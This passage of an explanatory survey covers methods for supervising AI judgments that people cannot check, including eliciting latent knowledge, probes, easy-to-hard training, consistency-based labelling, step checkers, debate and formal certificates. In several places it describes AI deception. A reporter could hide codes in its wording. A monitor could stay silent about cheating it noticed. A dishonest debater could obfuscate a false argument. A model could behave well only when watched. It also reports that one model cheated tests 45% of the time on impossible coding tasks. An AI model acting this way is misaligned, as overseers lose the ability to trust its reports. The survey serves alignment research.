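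*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another approach, which needs no labelled answers. It trains one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. No human grades the descriptions, which removes the most direct pressure to imitate human beliefs.

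Many entrants in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) contest had suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI guess the predictor's activations. ARC replied that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. It could also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle, and use those answers as a code. The other AI would learn the code and guess the activations correctly even though the answers were false. Limiting the wording and checking the answers for consistency would make this harder but might not rule it out.

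*Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* applies these descriptions to monitors, models that watch other models for cheating. A monitor sometimes notices cheating that it doesn't mention in its verdict. On some of the datasets, the descriptions revealed this better than the verdicts did, but reading the monitor's chain of thought revealed more still. The descriptions and the chain of thought caught partly different cases, so using both may work best. For conclusions that a model reaches by reasoning, the chain of thought is currently the better source, at least when the model isn't trying to hide them.

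The Alignment Research Center moved from asking the model questions to studying why it gives its answers. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for every possible predictor at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example with a different approach. On ordinary days, the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is a diamond in the room. If it makes the same prediction because somebody has tampered with the camera, the prediction has a different cause inside the network. A method that could recognise the usual cause could raise an alarm when it is missing, without translating anything into human terms.

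This would also suit a reasoning model that is learning to please its evaluator. The model might call textbook proofs "sound" because it checked every step, but call an unreadable proof "sound" because it expected the referee to be satisfied. This change in why it answers "sound" would be the warning sign, even though no person could check its answer about the unreadable proof.

However, an unusual cause isn't always a bad one. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discusses how such anomalies relate to bad behaviour as one of the core problems. This problem could be especially difficult for superhuman judgments, because a model that finds a new way to verify a proof also reaches its verdict for a new reason. Flagging every new method would mean rejecting many of the answers people most want from the model, but allowing new methods might mean missing new ways of deceiving the referee.

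The method also needs explanations of how large networks produce their outputs, which ARC is still working on. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano announces his return as executive director to pursue such explanations and use them to detect misalignment. He calls the plan "an ambitious bet".

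## How can a judgment be supervised when it exists only after long reasoning?

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to make a model report honestly on conclusions that people can't check. A supervisor who wants a verdict on a long new proof therefore has to choose among partial methods, which ask different things of her:

| Method | What she supplies | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Read out the verdict after the model has reasoned | Up to about 1,000 checked verdicts | A score for each new verdict |
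| Train on easier questions | Correct labels on questions people can check | A model that also judges harder questions |
| Let the model pick consistent labels | Unlabelled questions and a few rules of consistency | A full set of labels |
| Check steps, or hear a debate | Judgments on single steps or disputed claims | A verdict on the whole argument |
| Demand a certificate | A program that checks certificates | Near certainty, where a certificate exists |

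### Reading out the verdict

A researcher can let the model reason about each proof until it reaches a verdict, then apply a probe to its activations. She fits the probe on proofs whose soundness she already knows. Zhang and colleagues needed at most 1,000 examples from each set of problems to fit their correctness probes. A probe fitted to an ordinary chat model did much worse than one fitted to a reasoning model built on the same base model, so training in long reasoning seems to make correctness easier to read from the activations.

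The probe can't detect more than the reasoning found. Suppose half of her proofs have a flaw, and the model finds it in 70% of those and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 proofs, it objects to 35 and accepts 65, of which 15 are flawed. If a missed flaw leaves no trace in the activations, the best possible probe also accepts all 65 and judges 85 of the 100 correctly. More labels can train the probe to give each accepted proof a 77% chance of being sound, which is useful, but they can't train it to identify the 15 flawed ones.

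A probe can still be more accurate than the model's stated verdict, because the model may have detected a flaw that it doesn't report. To catch flaws the model didn't detect, a supervisor needs to improve its reasoning. She could have the model judge each proof three times and reject the proof if any attempt finds a flaw. If each attempt independently missed 30% of flaws, all three would miss only 2.7% of them. But if the model hasn't learned the technique needed to spot a flaw, it will probably miss that flaw every time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents with the same parameters and training data make correlated errors.

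Reasoning is also expensive. Suppose she wants 10,000 judgments on questions of 1,000 tokens each:

| Where the probe reads | Tokens the model reads | Tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the question | 10 million | None |
| After 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 10 million | 20 million |
| After 20,000 tokens of reasoning | 10 million | 200 million |
| After 1 million tokens of reasoning | 10 million | 10 billion |

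For 10,000 questions, reading the model at the end of each question takes 10,000 passes. Reading it after 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 200 million, because each written token needs its own pass. Anthropic's attack on AES cost about $100 per million output tokens. At that rate, generating the reasoning would cost $20,000 at 20,000 tokens per question and $1 million at a million tokens per question. A million tokens is at the low end of the estimates for the mathematical results of October 2026.

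Stopping early would help only a little, because the 24% saving that Zhang and colleagues achieved would still leave 152 million of the 200 million tokens.

### Training on questions people can check

If people can't grade hard questions, they can train a model on easy ones and hope that it applies the same standard to the rest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well this works with

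supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard test questions, after training on easy questions, no training, or training on hard questions. If a model scores 50% untrained, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, the easy questions recover 0.8 of the gap.

Hase and colleagues usually found values between 0.7 and 1, on questions from primary-school science to college physics. They let the models reason in writing on two of their four sets of questions. For school word problems, they counted problems with two or three steps as easy and those with 6 to 11 as hard. The training could be as little as eight worked examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge and skills that the model can apply at any level of difficulty. Training on easy questions sometimes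 worked better than training on hard ones, because people make fewer mistakes when labelling easy questions. Even people with doctorates get up to 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong.

The recovered gap may shrink when the test questions are much harder than the training questions, and an 11-step word problem is still much easier than a research proof. The recovered gap is also a relative measure, like the performance gap recovered in the weak-to-strong experiments, so it can be high while accuracy stays poor.

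Judging solutions may transfer to harder problems better than writing them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains an evaluator on easy mathematics problems and then uses it to score a model's solutions to harder ones. With human supervision only on levels 1 to 3 of a five-level set, this method could beat ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on all five levels.

Studies that apply reinforcement learning directly to easy problems are less encouraging. In *POPE* (2026), a model trained on 256 easy and 256 hard problems together improved faster on the hard problems at first than a model trained only on the hard ones, but then levelled off at a lower score. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on the two simplest levels of mathematics problems improved results on the third level, with smaller and smaller gains beyond that. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained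 on hard problems could also solve easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did not improve on hard ones. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Labels on easy problems, only 10% of the data, followed by rounds of self-training, improved a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by 12.1%, though a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved by only 3.5%.

These results are consistent with each other if training on easy labels mostly teaches a model which of its existing skills to use. Such training can get a model to check proofs it already knows how to check, but it probably won't teach the model to check proofs beyond its ability.

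The supervisor also has trouble checking whether the transfer worked. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model learns to predict the results of flawed tests, and nobody can grade the new ones it designs. They suggest rehearsing on questions that experts can grade but other people can't, and on research finished after the model's training data ended.

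### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget for labels. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and of a label from a small, unreliable model at 10 cents. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the unreliable labels first and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget:

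| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

With a small budget, the unreliable labels still move the model toward correct judgments. Once the model has learned what it can from them, a few correct labels help more than thousands of additional unreliable ones. Larger models need fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a set of exam questions after fine-tuning on ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's service accepts.

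These experiments used ordinary questions that models answer in a single pass. Long reasoning makes every training example more expensive, because each one also needs its own chain of thought. If the chain of thought costs $2, an example with a $0.10 unreliable label costs $2.10 and one with a $1 correct label costs $3, so the unreliable labels lose most of their price advantage. The added cost matters less when an expert's label costs hundreds of dollars, as it could for a long proof. For a superhuman judgment, nobody can supply a correct label at any price. The supervisor has to choose between correct labels on easier questions and unreliable labels on the questions she cares about. The results of Hase and colleagues favour the easier questions, provided that they aren't too much easier.

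### Letting the model pick consistent labels

A supervisor could also do without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own examples and searched for the set of labels with the highest

score = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first part, weighted by the constant α, is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. The second part counts pairs of labels that can't both be right. Without it, the search may give every example the same label, which would make the labels easy to predict but useless.

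In one illustration, the model judges whether honesty is more harmless than lying, whether writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each claim. The rules require only that exactly one claim in each pair be true. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless gives the most predictable set of labels, because one idea of harmlessness explains both.

The search starts with eight random labels. At each step it labels or relabels one example, fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score goes up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned or prompted the model with the resulting labels.

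| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a word problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which author of two blog posts is male? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Which chat reply is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from one person each) |

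The blog post task comes closest to requiring a superhuman judgment, since human annotators got only about 60% of the pairs right. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

The method fails when the concept the supervisor wants isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun and asking the model which of two poems was better. Its labels were no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

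The same weakness affects answers the model hasn't worked out. Suppose the model has to label 100 numbers of 40 digits each, half of them prime, without reasoning. It can't predict the true labels better than a coin toss, so the true labels score about 100 × log 0.5, or −69, before multiplying by α. Labels that depend only on whether the first digit is above 4 are easy to predict. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95, they score about −5, and the search will prefer them because it favours patterns the model can follow in one pass, whether or not they are true.

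The supervisor could have the model reason first and then look for consistent verdicts. But the method puts the other labelled examples in the prompt, as many as 160 for chat replies. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning each, they would take up 3.2 million tokens, so she would have to include only their verdicts. Choosing the most common verdict over many attempts is simpler, but as with majority voting in training, the attempts can reach the same wrong answer.

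In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much simpler methods did nearly as well as the original one. For word problems and chat replies, fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, with contradictions removed, was almost enough. With over ten times as many examples, accuracy rose by about 10 points when the labels were correct, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance.

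They also had trouble reproducing the original method. On chat replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. A supervisor without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop. The method is also slow, because each new label requires a pass for every label already in the set, so 10,000 examples would need at least 50 million passes.

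Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods, and probes trained on easy questions, under less convenient conditions:

- They added a note to each word problem that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points.
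- They asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.
- They asked which computer commands were malicious, after training almost entirely on safe ones. Only the probe trained on easy questions got above an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.
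- They mixed word problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

All the methods judged statements without a chain of thought, so these results don't show whether reasoning would help. Canavan and colleagues stress that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods only where they have no correct labels to compare with.

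*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why consistency works. It shows that searching for consistent answers amounts to preferring the answers that are easiest to compress using a pretrained model. This works well if the model closely approximates whatever produces the right answers, so the supervision in effect comes from the training text. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports success in using the method to predict the opinions of different groups of people. This fits the theory, because training text contains many such opinions. The method's labels did as well as real survey answers on one test (71.7% against 71.2%), though for some countries they brought no improvement. If the training text answers a question wrongly but consistently, the method will probably choose the wrong answer.

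### Checking the steps

Instead of the verdict, the supervisor can check the reasoning that led to it. A process reward model is a model trained to judge each step of a solution. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the probabilities it gives that each step is correct, then

P(first error is at step j) = c₁ × c₂ × … × c(j−1) × (1 − c(j))

If a solution has three steps rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, and the probability that there is no error is 0.22. These ratings show the supervisor which step to check as well as how likely the solution is to contain an error.

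Training a model to check reasoning step by step normally requires experts to mark the first error in thousands of solutions. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, avoid this by using a language model to score possible error positions. They write a plus sign after each step that precedes a possible error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measure the probability the language model assigns to those signs. They score several solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples, and train a checker to find the error positions that score highest. The checker was up to 15 points better at finding first errors than the same language model judging each solution separately. As a reward for reinforcement learning, it was more robust than a checker trained on human labels, though models still sometimes learned to exploit it.

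The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and code, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and open-ended work often has no labels for individual steps. A checker's errors also accumulate over long arguments. A checker that wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps would reject at least one step in 87% of sound proofs with 200 steps. To pass 90% of them, it could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 2,000.

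### Can the supervisor trust the text?

Checking a model's written steps is useful only if the steps matter to the verdict. If every step of a complete proof is sound, the theorem is true, even if the model guessed it first and wrote the proof afterwards. But when a model judges that a plan is safe, the text rarely gives a complete argument. The supervisor has to rely partly on the model's judgment, so she needs to know whether the text gives the model's real reasons.

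A model's written reasoning is probably a better record of its thinking on hard questions, where it has to write down intermediate results that won't fit into one forward pass. On graduate science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed its answer about as early as its activations did, but on recall questions the text revealed it later.

The written reasoning can still leave out a lot. GPT-6 Astra can do work in a single pass that takes people about 15 minutes, so a reader may see only the results of steps that she would need minutes to check. A model can also act on a reason it never reports, as Hao and colleagues found when they inserted thoughts into models' reasoning. Boppana and colleagues argue that a monitor reading this text is at best a cooperative listener to a model that isn't a cooperative speaker, since training rewards clear communication only indirectly, if at all. Even the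 length of a chain of thought is an unreliable guide to the problem's difficulty, according to work they cite.

A suspicious step in the reasoning text is good evidence of a problem, but finding no such step is weaker evidence that there is no problem.

### Debate and hidden flaws

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions in front of a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. Suppose one system has written a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. They argue until they disagree about only one fact, such as which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest.

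People seem to learn from such debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debates on ten scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain that increase. Debate sometimes made weaker language models more accurate as judges and sometimes less accurate.

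*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests when debate helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one's answers. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than when it saw only the first model's defence, on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. In the other two, debate made no difference. There the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the criticism without checking it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A program could check every answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge can't verify a criticism.

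The main theoretical weakness of debate is the obfuscated arguments problem, which researchers first found in experiments. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many smaller claims, most of them true and all of them hard to check. The other debater may be sure that there is a flaw but unable to find it. If an argument has 100 steps with one hidden error, and she can challenge only one step, she has a 1% chance of picking the right one. The judge can't distinguish this debate from one about a sound argument.

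Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues propose a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice splits her argument into claims, and Bob gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim. Suppose her argument needs all 100 of its claims to be true, but one is false and neither of them knows which. Bob can give every claim 99%, which puts the whole argument at only 37% if he treats the claims as independent. Alice can't show that any one of his estimates is wrong, so she loses, even though Bob never found the flaw.

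Bob can do the same to a sound proof. Each 99% is only one point too low, so Alice gains little by disputing any one of them, but together they make the whole proof seem unlikely to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice wins therefore applies only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't much affect the conclusion. A long proof in which every step has to hold seems unstable, unless Alice can find a more stable way to divide it. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safe but would leave the supervisor without many of the verdicts she wants.

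The paper's history shows how hard such checking is. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Certificates

A certificate is evidence that a simple, trusted program can check, so a guess with a valid certificate is as good as the result of a long calculation. A number's factors certify that it is composite. A certificate can also show that a number is prime. For 101, it consists of the number 2 and the prime factors of 100, which are 2 and 5. The checker raises 2 to the powers 100, 50 (100/2) and 20 (100/5), and divides each result by 101. The remainders are 1, 100 and 95. Only a prime can give a remainder of 1 for the first power and something else for the other two, so 101 is prime. The same method works for a 40-digit prime once someone has found the prime factors of the number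 just below it.

For a theorem, the certificate is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. This rules out the hidden flaws that defeat debate, and the supervisor doesn't need to trust the model's account of its reasoning. The supervisor can therefore rely on the October proofs that OpenAI's model also wrote in Lean, even if nobody has understood them yet. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. A proof that a program always returns a sorted list is worthless if the specification doesn't require the list to contain the original items, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

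Tests are a weaker kind of certificate because a program can pass them without working correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, according to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite.

Some of the judgments people most want from advanced models have no certificate that someone could check. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that humans judge with systematic errors.

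Whether a model is safe to deploy is one such judgment. Someone could prove narrow properties, such as that a program never writes outside its own folder, but a general claim of safety covers situations that nobody can list in advance and depends on what counts as harm. The evidence also has to come from indirect tests, and combining their results takes judgment. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all need the same assumption to work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current forms of debate can't handle such correlations well.

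Intent also has no certificate. A model that behaves well because it is honest can produce exactly the same text as one that behaves well because it expects to be watched. A proof about intent would therefore have to concern the calculation inside the model, and nobody has a formal definition of deceptive intent that such a proof could use.

Evidence about research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, arrives late. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. A supervisor can test a model's taste by asking it to choose between research directions from a few years ago and comparing its choices with what happened, provided its training data ended before the results came in. For untried directions,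 the supervisor has only the model's record on the old ones.
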